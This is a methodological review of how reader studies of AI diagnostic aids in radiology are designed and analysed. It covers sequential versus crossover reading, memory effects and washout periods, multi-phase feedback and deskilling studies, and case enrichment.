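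The control costs some precision. If all the readings were independent, the 95% interval around the six-point effect would run from about 2 to 10 points. Had the researchers shown the AI's output in all 1,000 readings, the interval would have been narrower, from about 6.7 to 11.3 points, but it would have been an interval for the AI and the second look combined. (In practice, both intervals would probably be wider, because readings by the same person or of the same case tend to resemble one another.)

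Readers also have to look carefully the second time when they don't have the AI's output. If they spend 12 seconds considering the output but only two seconds looking again without it, subtracting the changes they make without AI removes too little of the effect of looking again. Researchers can record the time spent in each condition and set a minimum.

For software intended as a second reader, the FDA mentions a more demanding control in which two clinicians read each case. The second clinician may notice something that the first would miss however many times she looked, so this comparison shows whether the software is a good substitute for one.

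### Sequential reading compared with separate sessions

Only a few studies have used both sequential and separate-session readings. In an early comparison using lung nodules, Beiden and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs in the estimated benefit of computer assistance, and about the same total variation in readers' scores. They favoured the sequential design. Two later comparisons reached similar conclusions, but each could detect only one of the possible biases.

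Obuchowski and colleagues compared unaided readings from a separate session with unaided readings that the same readers made just before seeing the software's marks. In one study, three radiologists looked for lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 200 patients. In the other, 19 readers looked for polyps on the colon scans of 100 patients. The gains below compare each unaided score with the same aided score, with 95% intervals in brackets.

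| Measure, per patient | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the marks | Aided | Gain over separate session | Gain over reading just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, AUC | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.740 | 0.013 (−0.091 to 0.116) | 0.003 (−0.035 to 0.040) |
| Polyps, AUC | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.016 (−0.002 to 0.034) | 0.011 (0.0003 to 0.022) |
| Polyps, sensitivity | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% | 5.5 points (1.5 to 9.7) | 3.4 points (1.5 to 5.4) |
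| Polyps, specificity | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% | −2.5 points (−5.1 to 0.02) | −1.3 points (−2.5 to −0.2) |

Readers' unaided AUCs and sensitivity were slightly higher just before the marks appeared than in a separate session, so the sequential design gave smaller estimates of the software's benefit. Undercalling before the marks appeared would have made those estimates larger. In the polyp study, specificity was also a little lower just before the marks, which suggests that readers were calling more polyps. The differences were small, and the sequential design's confidence intervals were much narrower. For polyps, the improvement in AUC was statistically significant in the sequential design, even though the estimate was smaller than with separate sessions.

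However, both gains were calculated using an aided reading that immediately followed an unaided one. If the second look improved that aided reading, it increased both gains equally. The comparison can test for undercalling, but it can't measure the effect of extra time.

The bone-suppression experiment has the reverse limitation, because it compared several aided readings with a single unaided one. The AUC was 0.827 unaided and 0.868 when readers saw the bone-suppressed image immediately afterwards. When readers had that image from the start, the AUC was 0.847 in a session at least a week before or after the unaided reading, and 0.862 in another session five months later. The sequential gain of 0.041 was therefore larger than the separate-session gains of 0.020 and 0.035, as expected if the second look helped, but the aided readings did not differ significantly from one another. This comparison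 would not have revealed undercalling, which would have lowered the unaided score and so inflated all three gains equally.

In the same experiment, the sequential design took 192 minutes per reader on average, compared with 275 or 257 minutes for the unaided reading plus one or the other of the two separate aided readings. Readers' ratings also agreed much more closely within a sitting. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between unaided and aided ratings was 0.90 in the sequential reading and about 0.72 in separate sessions. Agreement between two aided readings in separate sessions was also 0.72, so readers' ratings changed about as much between sessions when both were aided as when only one was.

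These comparisons suggest that a sequential design is often accurate enough, and that any bias is as likely to shrink the apparent benefit as to inflate it. Bias matters more when the benefit is small. For bone suppression, the sequential gain differed from the smaller of the two separate-session gains by 0.021, about half of the sequential gain. All the comparisons tested older reading aids that improved accuracy only modestly. Readers have more to gain by waiting for the output of a model that is usually right, so undercalling could be a bigger problem in studies of current AI.

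### Varying when the output appears

Researchers can study the effect of committing to an answer by showing readers the same AI's output either before or after they give their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the order made no significant difference to clinicians' overall scores. But on the final diagnosis and the choice of next steps, clinicians who saw the language model's assessment before giving their own scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it afterwards (interval 1.1 to 16).

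This is consistent with clinicians being slow to give up a diagnosis they had already settled on. The model alone scored 87%, higher than any group, so resisting its advice would usually have been a mistake. With a less accurate model, the same resistance might have helped. The result needs repeating, though, because it concerns only part of the score, and the trial found no significant difference in how well the two groups gave evidence for and against each diagnosis.

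In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) tested a smaller difference in timing. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three sessions at least 18 days apart. They worked without AI, with the AI's marks visible immediately, or with the marks hidden until they pressed a button. The AUC was 0.800 without AI, 0.829 with immediate marks and 0.830 with marks on request. Reading times did not differ significantly either.

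Having to ask for the marks did not protect the radiologists from the AI's mistakes. Gommers separated out 48 cases in which the AI had given a cancer a low score or a healthy patient a high one. On these, the AUC was 0.383 without AI, 0.213 with immediate marks and 0.230 with marks on request. (Values below 0.5 are possible because these were cases selected for being misleading, and they evidently misled the radiologists too.)

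But in both AI conditions, the radiologists could see the AI's overall category of suspicion as soon as they opened a case. The experiment therefore compares two versions of concurrent reading and doesn't show whether deciding before seeing any AI output would have helped. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would also have liked to hide the overall category.

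### Matching the design to the way clinicians will use the AI

The FDA's advice to test second readers with a sequential design makes sense because the design matches how clinicians should use such software. The extra time is then less of a problem, since the FDA raises it as a concern when the reading conditions in the study differ from those in the product's instructions. A clinic that follows the instructions will get the second look along with the AI's marks, so in the worked example it could expect the full nine-point gain. The six-point figure still matters when deciding whether to buy the software, because the clinic could gain the other three points without the software by asking its radiologists to look again.

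A clinician using a concurrent aid has no earlier decision to revise, so a sequential study doesn't reflect how the aid would be used in practice. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) used a crossover design instead, because its researchers thought the sequential design of earlier chest X-ray studies might have biased the results. Six observers read 228 X-rays with and without AI. With AI, their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.98 and their reading times fell from 10–65 seconds to 6–27 seconds. A sequential study could not have found this reduction in reading time, because its aided reading begins only after the unaided one has ended.

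A study of a concurrent aid can still collect initial decisions on some of its cases. In the first two sessions of the bone-suppression experiment, readers read half the cases sequentially, first without the software and then with it, and had the software from the start on the other half. The concurrent half shows how accurate readers are when they use the software as intended, and the sequential half shows which diagnoses they change.

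## Reading the same case twice

The length of washout a crossover study needs depends on what readers might remember from the first session, because different memories bias the comparison in different ways.

Haygood and Evans (2018) give an example in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*. Haygood, a radiologist, took part in a colleague's study of lung nodules. On her second viewing of a chest X-ray, she found two nodules and was about to move on when she realised she had seen the image before and remembered three. She kept looking until she found the third.

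### What a reader can carry over

Haygood recognised the image and remembered her own answer. A reader might instead remember the AI's answer. She might also spot an abnormality more easily because she has seen it before, which could happen even if she doesn't recognise the case.

| What she carries over | What it does to the second reading | Bias if everyone starts unaided | Bias if the order is balanced |
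|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the image | She may hurry, or look harder than usual | Could go either way | Cancels if she reacts the same way with and without AI |
| Her own answer | She repeats it | AI's effect looks too small | AI's effect looks too small |
| The AI's answer | Her unaided answer leans towards it | None, because she hasn't seen it yet | AI's effect looks too small |
| A better eye for the abnormality | She finds it more easily | AI's benefit looks too large | Cancels if the improvement is the same with and without AI |

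Haygood and Evans consider balancing the reading order the most helpful safeguard against memory effects. It works when the first reading makes readers better at spotting the abnormality the second time, but not when readers repeat their earlier answers.

Suppose readers are right 70% of the time without AI and 76% with it, and in the second session they repeat their earlier answer on a fifth of the cases. Readers who start unaided then score 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 70 = 74.8% with AI, a gain of 4.8 points. Readers who start with AI score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 76 = 71.2% without it, again a gain of 4.8 points. Both orders understate the six-point effect by the same amount, so averaging them doesn't remove the error. The first session alone would give an unbiased estimate, but a much less precise one.

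### How well radiologists recognise X-rays

Radiologists are bad at recognising X-rays they have seen before. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (Ryan, Haygood and colleagues, 2011), 24 experienced radiologists looked at chest X-rays and judged which vein held the tip of a catheter. One to three days later, they saw a second set, half of it new, and rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that each image had been in the first. At the study's two centres, they rated an average of 2.5 and 4.9 of the 20 repeated images as "definitely included". Rating the images at random would have put 3.3 in each of the six categories. The radiologists showed some memory of the images, but mainly in their less confident ratings.

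Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, tested memory over a longer gap. Twelve radiologists tried to memorise 72 chest X-rays, seeing each for three seconds, and then immediately sorted 72 images, half of them repeats, into old and new. In a second experiment, 11 radiologists did the same with X-rays of bones and joints. They also took a delayed test on a separate set of these images, 27 to 68 days after studying them.

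In a more recent experiment, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, tested radiologists' memory without warning, having told them that the study was about reporting software. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis each interpreted ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, saw X-rays of six of the same patients and six new patients. The repeats were follow-up X-rays, so the radiologists had to recognise the patient from a different image.

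| Experiment | Time since first viewing | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, chest | None | 65% |
| Evans and colleagues, bones and joints | None | 72% |
| Fink and colleagues, chest | Median of 35 hours | 65% |
| Ryan and colleagues, chest | 1 to 3 days | 67% |
| Evans and colleagues, bones and joints | 27 to 68 days | 50% |

X-rays seem to be hard to remember because they look so much alike. The radiologists who scored 65% on chest X-rays scored 85% on photographs of varied everyday scenes. Trying to remember X-rays doesn't seem to help much. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), readers who knew a memory test was coming did no better than those who didn't, and overall accuracy was 60.7%.

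The 50% figure after several weeks is fairly precise, with a standard error of one percentage point. But participants in a reader study may remember more, because these radiologists had seen each image for only three seconds. Those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent nearly three minutes on each patient, and longer viewing generally improves memory.

Averages also obscure large differences in how memorable cases are. Haygood says she has several times dictated a report on a normal chest X-ray, then opened the same X-ray and started a second report without noticing. Yet after four years she immediately recognised a forearm X-ray and the patient's name, because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel that carries blood into the bone.

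Radiologists who recognise an image may still not repeat their earlier answer. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues, in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, compared radiologists' two readings of the catheter's position. The radiologists were no more consistent on images they recognised, and if anything slightly less so. This is weak evidence against the second row of the first table, because some of the "recognised" images must have been lucky guesses, which would make any real difference look smaller. The question also had only two possible answers, so two readings would often agree by chance.

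### Memory without recognition

A reader who doesn't recognise a case may still be influenced by having read it. Haygood and Evans describe an accidental test of this by a researcher named Kallergi. She had two readers interpret whole-body PET/CT scans of patients with thyroid cancer. After a planned gap, they were to interpret them again with extra high-resolution scans of the head and neck. While she was away, the readers did the second reading within two days. They assured her they hadn't remembered the cases. She had them repeat the second reading a month later, and the results differed significantly from both earlier sets, which had been similar to each other.

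The last two readings used the same scans, so the scans can't explain the difference between them. The readers may have been repeating their first judgements without knowing it. But there were only two readers, and a reader's threshold for calling something abnormal can drift over a month, which could produce the same pattern even if the readers remembered none of the cases.

Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, tested whether having seen an abnormality clearly makes it easier to see again. Thirty-four radiologists looked at abnormal mammograms for three seconds each and rated whether each showed a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium). Each mammogram appeared at five levels of visual noise, going from clear to noisy in some blocks of trials and from noisy to clear in others.

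At the highest noise level, the radiologists' AUC was 0.60 if they had already seen the clear version of the mammogram and 0.55 if they hadn't. They could have scored higher by recognising the breast and remembering their answer. To make recognition harder, Schill and colleagues considered the breasts' outlines when choosing the mammograms for each block. They also shuffled the images within each noise level. They interpret the difference as a change in what the radiologists could see.

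Recognizing an image requires a memory of having seen it, but an earlier viewing can help a reader find a faint mass even without that memory. Psychologists call this kind of influence *implicit memory*. A recognition test at seven weeks could therefore miss an effect that still matters for diagnosis.

However, the mammography experiment doesn't show that such an effect lasts for weeks. The repeats came within a block of 30 trials, so the radiologists saw the same breast again within minutes. The benefit also wasn't significant when averaged over all noise levels. If the benefit lasts, it probably matters most for subtle abnormalities, which researchers add when they enrich a study with difficult cases.

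The best evidence on long gaps comes from Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, in *Do physicians remember cases?* They had 48 pathology residents review breast biopsy slides and then, 9 to 39 months later, review five of the same cases and five new ones. Cases repeated for some residents were new to others, so differences between the cases could largely cancel out. The residents were not significantly faster or more confident on the repeated cases, and didn't find them easier. The same was true of residents who had waited only 9 to 14 months.

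Brunyé and colleagues take this as support for a washout of at least nine months. The result is better evidence that nine months is enough than that it is necessary, because nobody in the study waited less. With only five repeated cases per resident, the study could also have missed a small effect.

### How long to wait

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions in which readers see the same cases. It says longer gaps may be advisable and asks manufacturers who propose a different gap for supporting data. The guidance cites no study for the four-week figure.

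Haygood and Evans give a plausible basis for it. They cite work by Landauer showing that people do most of their forgetting within about a month, after which the rate levels off. They conclude that three or four weeks is most likely enough and that more than seven is probably unnecessary. Evans and colleagues see no need for more than a month and a half, and mention an older experiment in which people's recognition of photographs fell to chance after 28 days.

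The case for four weeks therefore rests on how quickly people stop recognising pictures, rather than on measurements of how much an earlier reading biases a later diagnosis, which is what people designing a reader study need to know. Four weeks is also at the very short end of the delays that Evans and colleagues tested. Their average delay was 50 days, so their result supports a gap of about seven weeks better than one of four.

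Some recent studies have left less time between readings than the FDA recommends. The minimum gap was two weeks in Agarwal and colleagues' crossover and 18 days in Gommers's mammography study. Their results may still be sound, since radiologists recognise chest X-rays only somewhat better than chance even after a day or two. But a study with a two-week gap has to justify it with its own evidence, for example by testing whether AI advice from an earlier reading affected a later one.

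When readers can return at any time, a gap of six or seven weeks is sensible. It is little harder to arrange than four weeks and is closer to the delay at which recognition had disappeared. A shorter gap may be reasonable if waiting would mean losing readers, especially when the images are as uniform as chest X-rays. Haygood and Evans would accept no gap at all if time is short and the order is balanced. This seems too lenient for a crossover, because balancing doesn't stop readers from repeating their earlier answers.

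### Safeguards other than waiting

Researchers should put the cases in a new random order for each reader and session. One image can prompt a reader to remember the next, and people tend to remember the first and last items in a series best. Haygood and Evans warn that some random-number generators produce the same "random" list every time, so researchers may want to check that the orders differ.

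A new order also prevents the same cases from always coming at the end of a long session. Haygood and Evans describe an analysis of six reader studies by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. Readers' sensitivity fell or their specificity rose during sessions of 60 or 100 cases, but not during sessions of 27 or 50. Using more cases makes each one harder to remember, but researchers may then have to split them over several sittings.

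Readers shouldn't get feedback until they have finished every session. If a radiologist learns after the first session that she missed a tumour in the left lung, she has a good reason to remember that X-ray and knows where to look if she sees it again. For the same reason, the software shouldn't let her reopen earlier cases.

Both Ryan and colleagues and Evans and colleagues advise against using images with striking incidental abnormalities (those unrelated to the question under study), because they are memorable. The abnormality that readers are looking for may be less of a problem. Misplaced catheters are unusual in practice, but in the catheter study they appeared in half the images and didn't make those images easier to recognise.

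Memorable cases aren't always obvious. Evans and colleagues asked radiologists to predict which images their peers would recognise. The predictions were some use for the varied X-rays of bones and joints, but not for chest X-rays. Removing memorable cases is also a problem if the disease is rare or the study is supposed to represent ordinary patients.

When the second session mixes new cases with old ones, readers can't assume they have seen every case before. Researchers can also compare results on the old and new cases. This comparison is easiest to interpret when each case is new to some readers and old to others, as in the pathology study.

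Researchers who ask readers which cases they recognise need to include new cases, so that they can correct for false recognition. In Fink and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists said they remembered 50% of the repeated patients, but they also said they remembered 20% of the new ones. If they guessed at the same rate on the repeated patients they did not recognise, they truly recognised only about 37% of the repeats.

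The recognition question should come after the last diagnosis, so that it doesn't encourage readers to search their memories while they work. Researchers can then repeat the main analysis without the recognised cases. They should interpret any change cautiously, because the recognised cases may have had more obvious abnormalities.

### Testing for carried-over AI advice

A reader may not know that advice she saw weeks ago still influences her, so asking her isn't enough. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the influence in their radiologists' answers. In the second session of their crossover, a radiologist read some X-rays without AI. Some of these had come with an AI prediction in the first session, and others hadn't. If the earlier predictions still influenced her, her answers should have been closer to the AI's on the first group than on the second.

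Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this. The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one. The same was true for X-rays that the radiologists read with AI in the second session.

How much this rules out depends on the margin of error. Advice on the screen moved the radiologists' probabilities about 0.03 closer to the AI's. If the 95% interval for the effect of earlier advice extended 0.015 either side of zero, it would rule out an influence more than half as strong as advice on the screen, but not one a quarter as strong. An influence of a quarter would be tolerable in most studies. For example, if the AI added six points to accuracy and a quarter of that carried over into later unaided readings, a balanced crossover would estimate the effect at 5.25 points.

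The test is much worse at detecting readers who repeat their own answers. The AI had moved those answers by only 0.03 on average, so a radiologist who repeated a fifth of them would be 0.006 closer to its predictions. A difference that small would be easy to miss, even though the same habit reduced a six-point gain to 4.8 points in the earlier example. The test also can't detect improvement that comes from having seen an X-ray before, because the radiologists had seen both groups of X-rays before.

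A null result may not apply to other kinds of AI output either. These radiologists saw only a list of probabilities, and they might have remembered a mark drawn around a nodule for longer. A mark could also help a reader see a real nodule again without remembering the AI's advice, and the test would count this as carried-over advice. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the test on cases where the AI was wrong, because a reader whose later answers lean towards the AI's mistakes can't have learned to see something that was really there.

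## Studies in several phases

Crossover studies bring readers back to reread the same cases. Other studies bring them back because the researchers have changed something in the meantime. They may have told the readers how well they did, trained them to use the AI, changed when its output appears, or taken the AI away to see whether the readers' own skills have declined.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents rated lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays in three workflows: without AI, with AI on demand, and with AI integrated into the reading.

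A study of training needs a phase without the AI to show that readers have learned something. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study of RADHawk, software that recommends reference material to residents as they work. Residents who used it scored 14% higher for reporting accuracy than a control group. But the researchers tested them while they still had the software, so the gain might have disappeared without it.

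Each phase should change only one thing. If researchers introduce training and a new version of the AI together and accuracy rises, they can't tell which helped. Readers may also get used to the software, tire of the study or gain experience at work between phases, so even a single change needs a comparison group that goes through the later phase without it.

### The prostate MRI study

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a study in two phases that differed in several ways. Eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a task on which even experienced radiologists often disagree. The AI gave a yes/no answer for each patient and outlined any suspicious areas. Biopsy results were the reference standard.

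In phase one, each radiologist read 75 cases, 23 of them with cancer, in a sequential design.

At least 30 days later, the radiologists returned for phase two, which opened with a page of personal feedback. The page showed each radiologist's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in phase one, before and after seeing the AI's output, alongside the AI's figures. It also listed how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had then changed their diagnosis, and how many of those changes were correct. To make sure the radiologists read the page, Chen and colleagues had them answer a question about one of the figures before continuing.

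The radiologists then read 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start and recorded only one decision on each. Fifty were chosen at random from the 75 cases in phase one, and the other 50 were new cases from a separate pool.

| Cases | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, all 75 cases | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Phase two, all 100 cases | Not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
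| Phase one, 50 shared cases | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Phase two, 50 shared cases | Not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

In phase one, AI assistance raised accuracy by a statistically significant three points. The aided radiologists scored lower than the AI alone in both phases, although the difference on the full set of cases in phase one could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues used the 50 shared cases to judge the effect of the new phase, and found no significant change on any measure. Aided accuracy on these cases fell slightly, from 65.7% to 64.7%. It rose from 66.2% to 69.6% across all cases, but those totals include cases that the phases did not share, so the rise is not good evidence that the feedback helped.

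### Easier cases in phase two

The totals rose because the new cases were easier. Half of the cases in phase two were shared and half were new, so the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two sets. If *x* is the aided radiologists' accuracy on the new cases, then (64.7 + *x*) / 2 = 69.6, which gives *x* = 74.5%. The AI was right on 76 of the 100 cases, including 35 of the 50 shared ones, so it was right on 41 of the 50 new cases, or 82%, compared with 70% of the shared cases.

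The AI received no feedback and learned nothing between the phases, so only the choice of cases can explain its higher score. The radiologists' aided accuracy was also 9.8 points higher on the new cases than on the shared ones, although they read both sets in the same phase under the same conditions. This difference turned a one-point fall on the shared cases into an overall rise of 3.4 points.

Each set contained 16 patients with significant cancer and 34 without, so the difference doesn't come from the share of cancers. Subtracting the shared cases from the phase-two totals again shows where it does come from:

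| | 50 shared cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's sensitivity | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| AI's specificity | 20 of 34 (59%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Aided radiologists' sensitivity, phase two | 87.5% | 78.9% |
| Aided radiologists' specificity, phase two | 54.0% | 72.4% |

The new cases were easier only among patients without significant cancer, and the cancers were, if anything, harder to find. Nobody read the new cases without AI, so it isn't clear whether the images were easier for radiologists or whether they did better because the AI gave them fewer false alarms.

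The feedback could still have helped on the new cases alone if the radiologists remembered and repeated their old answers to the shared cases, but after a month or more they probably recognised few of the scans. They also scored 7.5 points below the AI on the new cases, compared with 3.1 points below it in phase one. This gap should have narrowed if they had learned to use the AI better, although a more accurate AI can also widen it.

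Differences in difficulty this large are common between small sets of cases. If an AI is right 75% of the time and researchers draw two random sets of 50 cases from the same pool, its accuracy on the two sets will differ by 12 percentage points or more about one time in five.

The choice of cases also affects whether AI assistance appears to have worked in phase two. Chen and colleagues compared the aided accuracy of 69.6% on 100 cases with the unaided accuracy of 63.2% on the 75 cases in phase one. The p-value, the probability of a gain at least this large if the AI had no effect, was 0.026, below the usual threshold of 0.05. On the shared cases, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.7%, with a p-value of 0.157. Fewer cases make significance harder to reach, but the estimated gain also shrank, from 6.4 percentage points to 2.2.

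### Separating feedback from timing

Even on the shared cases, the study can't show whether feedback works, because three things changed at once. By phase two, the radiologists had seen their feedback and had used the software and the AI on 75 cases. They also saw the AI's answer from the start instead of after making an initial decision. A benefit from one change could have masked harm from another.

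The same problem affects reading time. On the shared cases, the median time was 145 seconds in phase one, including both decisions, and 116 seconds in phase two. Some of the reduction must come from making one decision instead of two, but some may come from practice with the software.

This kind of feedback may have little effect. The page gave totals without identifying the cases the AI had got wrong, so a radiologist could learn from it whether to follow the AI more often, but not in which cases. The AI's accuracy in phase two was also higher than the 69.3% shown to the radiologists on the page. *Engaging with AI* (2025), another experiment in phases, likewise found that showing people performance figures did not significantly improve how well they distinguished right AI suggestions from wrong ones.

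A two-by-two design could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of when readers see the AI's output. After phase one, the researchers would randomly choose half of the readers to receive feedback. Within each half, they would randomly choose which readers saw the AI's output from the start and which saw it only after making an initial decision.

Suppose that experience adds two points to aided accuracy between the phases, feedback adds two more, and showing the output from the start takes away four. The change in accuracy on the shared cases would then be:

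| | Output after an initial decision | Output from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | +2 | −2 |
| Feedback | +4 | 0 |

Feedback adds two points in either column, and showing the output from the start subtracts four points in either row. Chen and colleagues' design has only the bottom-right group, so in this example it would show no change, even though feedback helped and the new timing did harm. The full design can also show an *interaction*, where feedback helps more with one timing than with the other.

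*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-by-two experiment that separated the effect of AI in training from its effect in practice. Medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer on CT scans and then diagnosed scans from real patients. Their accuracy was 68% without AI, 71% with AI only in training, 75% with AI only in practice, and 81% with both. AI in practice added seven percentage points for novices who had trained without it and ten for those who had trained with it. The interaction between AI in training and AI in practice was significant for sensitivity, but results on other measures were mixed.

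Eight radiologists are too few for four separate groups. Researchers can instead have every reader work with both timings, on different cases and in a balanced order. Feedback has to vary between readers because they can't unlearn it. The feedback comparison would still have only four readers in each group, so it could detect only a large effect.

### Using repeated and new cases

Repeated cases are the best way to measure change between phases, because their difficulty stays the same. New cases show whether an improvement extends to patients the readers haven't seen. If the feedback includes the right answers to individual cases, only new cases can test its effect, since readers may remember the answers. Chen and colleagues gave readers only totals as feedback, so repeating cases was reasonable.

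Cases that readers have used for training should also stay out of the main study. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers practised on 100 mammograms from a screening centre outside the study, with the AI's decision and the correct diagnosis provided. The researchers also ran a pilot with 28 cases and used none of them again.

Researchers should pool all the cases and randomly divide them into sets before phase one begins. For example, they could put 50 cases in set A, which everyone reads in both phases, and 50 each in sets B and C. Half the readers would read B in phase one and C in phase two, and the other half would do the reverse. If C is ten points easier than B and nothing else changes, readers who go from B to C appear to improve by ten points and those who go from C to B appear to get worse by ten, so the average change is zero.

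With this arrangement, each case in B and C is new to half the readers in phase two, and both phases use the same cases overall. Random division alone may leave one set with more diseased patients or more AI errors. Researchers can prevent this by dividing the cases within each of these categories.

The analysis of the shared cases should be paired, which means comparing each reader's answers to the same case in the two phases. Chen and colleagues' study has 8 × 50 = 400 such pairs. A hard case tends to lower accuracy in both phases, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Pairing isn't possible for cases that a reader saw in only one phase, so comparisons that use them are less precise.

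Studies should report results separately for shared cases, cases used only in phase one, and new cases, and give the AI's own accuracy on each set as a check on difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' study, the 25 cases used only in phase one were about as hard as the shared ones. The AI was right on 17 of them (68%), and the aided radiologists' accuracy was 67%. Both figures were higher on the new cases, at 82% for the AI and 74.5% for the aided radiologists. To measure the AI's benefit on new cases, the study would also need unaided readings of them.

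### Unaided skill after a period of AI use

Clinicians who use AI for months may learn from it, or they may lose some of their ability to work without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. Much of the concern about deskilling comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after.

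The two periods involved different patients, which creates the same problem as Chen and colleagues' new cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections of the study's critics, who pointed out that the patients differed in ways that affect detection rates.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) added a phase after the AI was removed. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The outcome was the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

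| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 1.03 times what they had been before AI, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Without that adjustment, the less experienced endoscopists appear to have kept more than half of their gain, but the three of the seven who had found the fewest polyps from the start performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If each of the seven had performed the same share of the group's procedures as in the first phase, the group's polyp detection rate in the last phase would have been about 30%.

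They conclude that the endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill. But the less experienced endoscopists performed their last-phase procedures an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and might have improved in that time without AI. If ordinary practice would have raised their detection rate by five points, an unchanged rate would mean that using the AI had left it five points lower than it would otherwise have been.

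The study therefore needs a comparison group of endoscopists, ideally assigned at random, who work without AI over the same months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build this comparison into their definition of the *skilling effect*:

Skilling effect = unaided performance after a period of AI use − unaided performance at the same time without any earlier AI use

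A negative value means that using the AI has reduced unaided skill, even if performance is no worse than at the start. A review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

A reader study can repeat the same images so that the patients don't change, but it still needs the comparison group. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months. The radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans that they had first reported before they had the AI, then read them again after three months without it.

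The radiologists reported at least one lung nodule on 37.8% of the scans in their original routine clinical reports, 26.5% just after they stopped using the AI, and 43.2% three months later. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a temporary decline followed by recovery, but recovery could not explain a rise above the original rate. The later two readings were done for a study, which may have changed how the radiologists searched or what they chose to report. They had also seen the scans three months before the final reading.

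A control group of radiologists who had never used AI could have reread their own old scans on the same schedule, to show how much the figures change without it. The study also had no reference standard, so some of the nodules missing from the second reading may have been false alarms that the radiologists had rightly stopped reporting.

He and colleagues included a group without AI in a second experiment, in which novices diagnosed 30 cases. Another group had AI for the first 15 cases only. Everyone read the last 15 unaided, and the group that had used AI was 10 points more accurate than the group that had never had it (interval 6 to 14). The novices seem to have learned from the AI, but a gain within 30 cases doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced clinicians who use AI for years.

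A hospital that wants all its clinicians to have AI can introduce it in stages, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group for those who already have it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in a random order. Researchers could give clinicians in both groups the same test cases to read unaided, once before anyone has the AI and again after some have used it for several months.

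## Choosing the cases, the AI's errors, the readers and the reference standard

In Chen and colleagues' prostate study, an easier set of new cases made the radiologists appear to improve. Reading the same cases with and without AI avoids that problem, but the result still depends on which cases the researchers chose, how often the AI was wrong on them, who read them and who decided the right answers.

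### Enriched sets of cases

Cancer appears in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, according to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). A study that needed 50 cancers would have to include nearly 17,000 women if it didn't select cases, so researchers usually enrich the set with extra cancers. The FDA accepts this. It also accepts a *stress test*, a set with extra cases that clinicians find difficult, as long as the product is meant for such patients. To test software that finds polyps of all sizes, for example, researchers might add more small ones.

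Enrichment distorts the share of positive calls that are right. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a set of 1,000 patients, half of them diseased, she makes 400 correct positive calls and 50 false alarms, so 89% of her positive calls are right. If only 1% of the patients are diseased, she makes eight correct positive calls and 99 false alarms, so only 7% are right. Researchers can correct for this if they know how common the disease is in practice.

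They can't so easily correct for a change in how readers behave. A radiologist who notices that half the cases show cancer may start to call cancer more readily, which changes her sensitivity and specificity too. The FDA calls this *context bias*.

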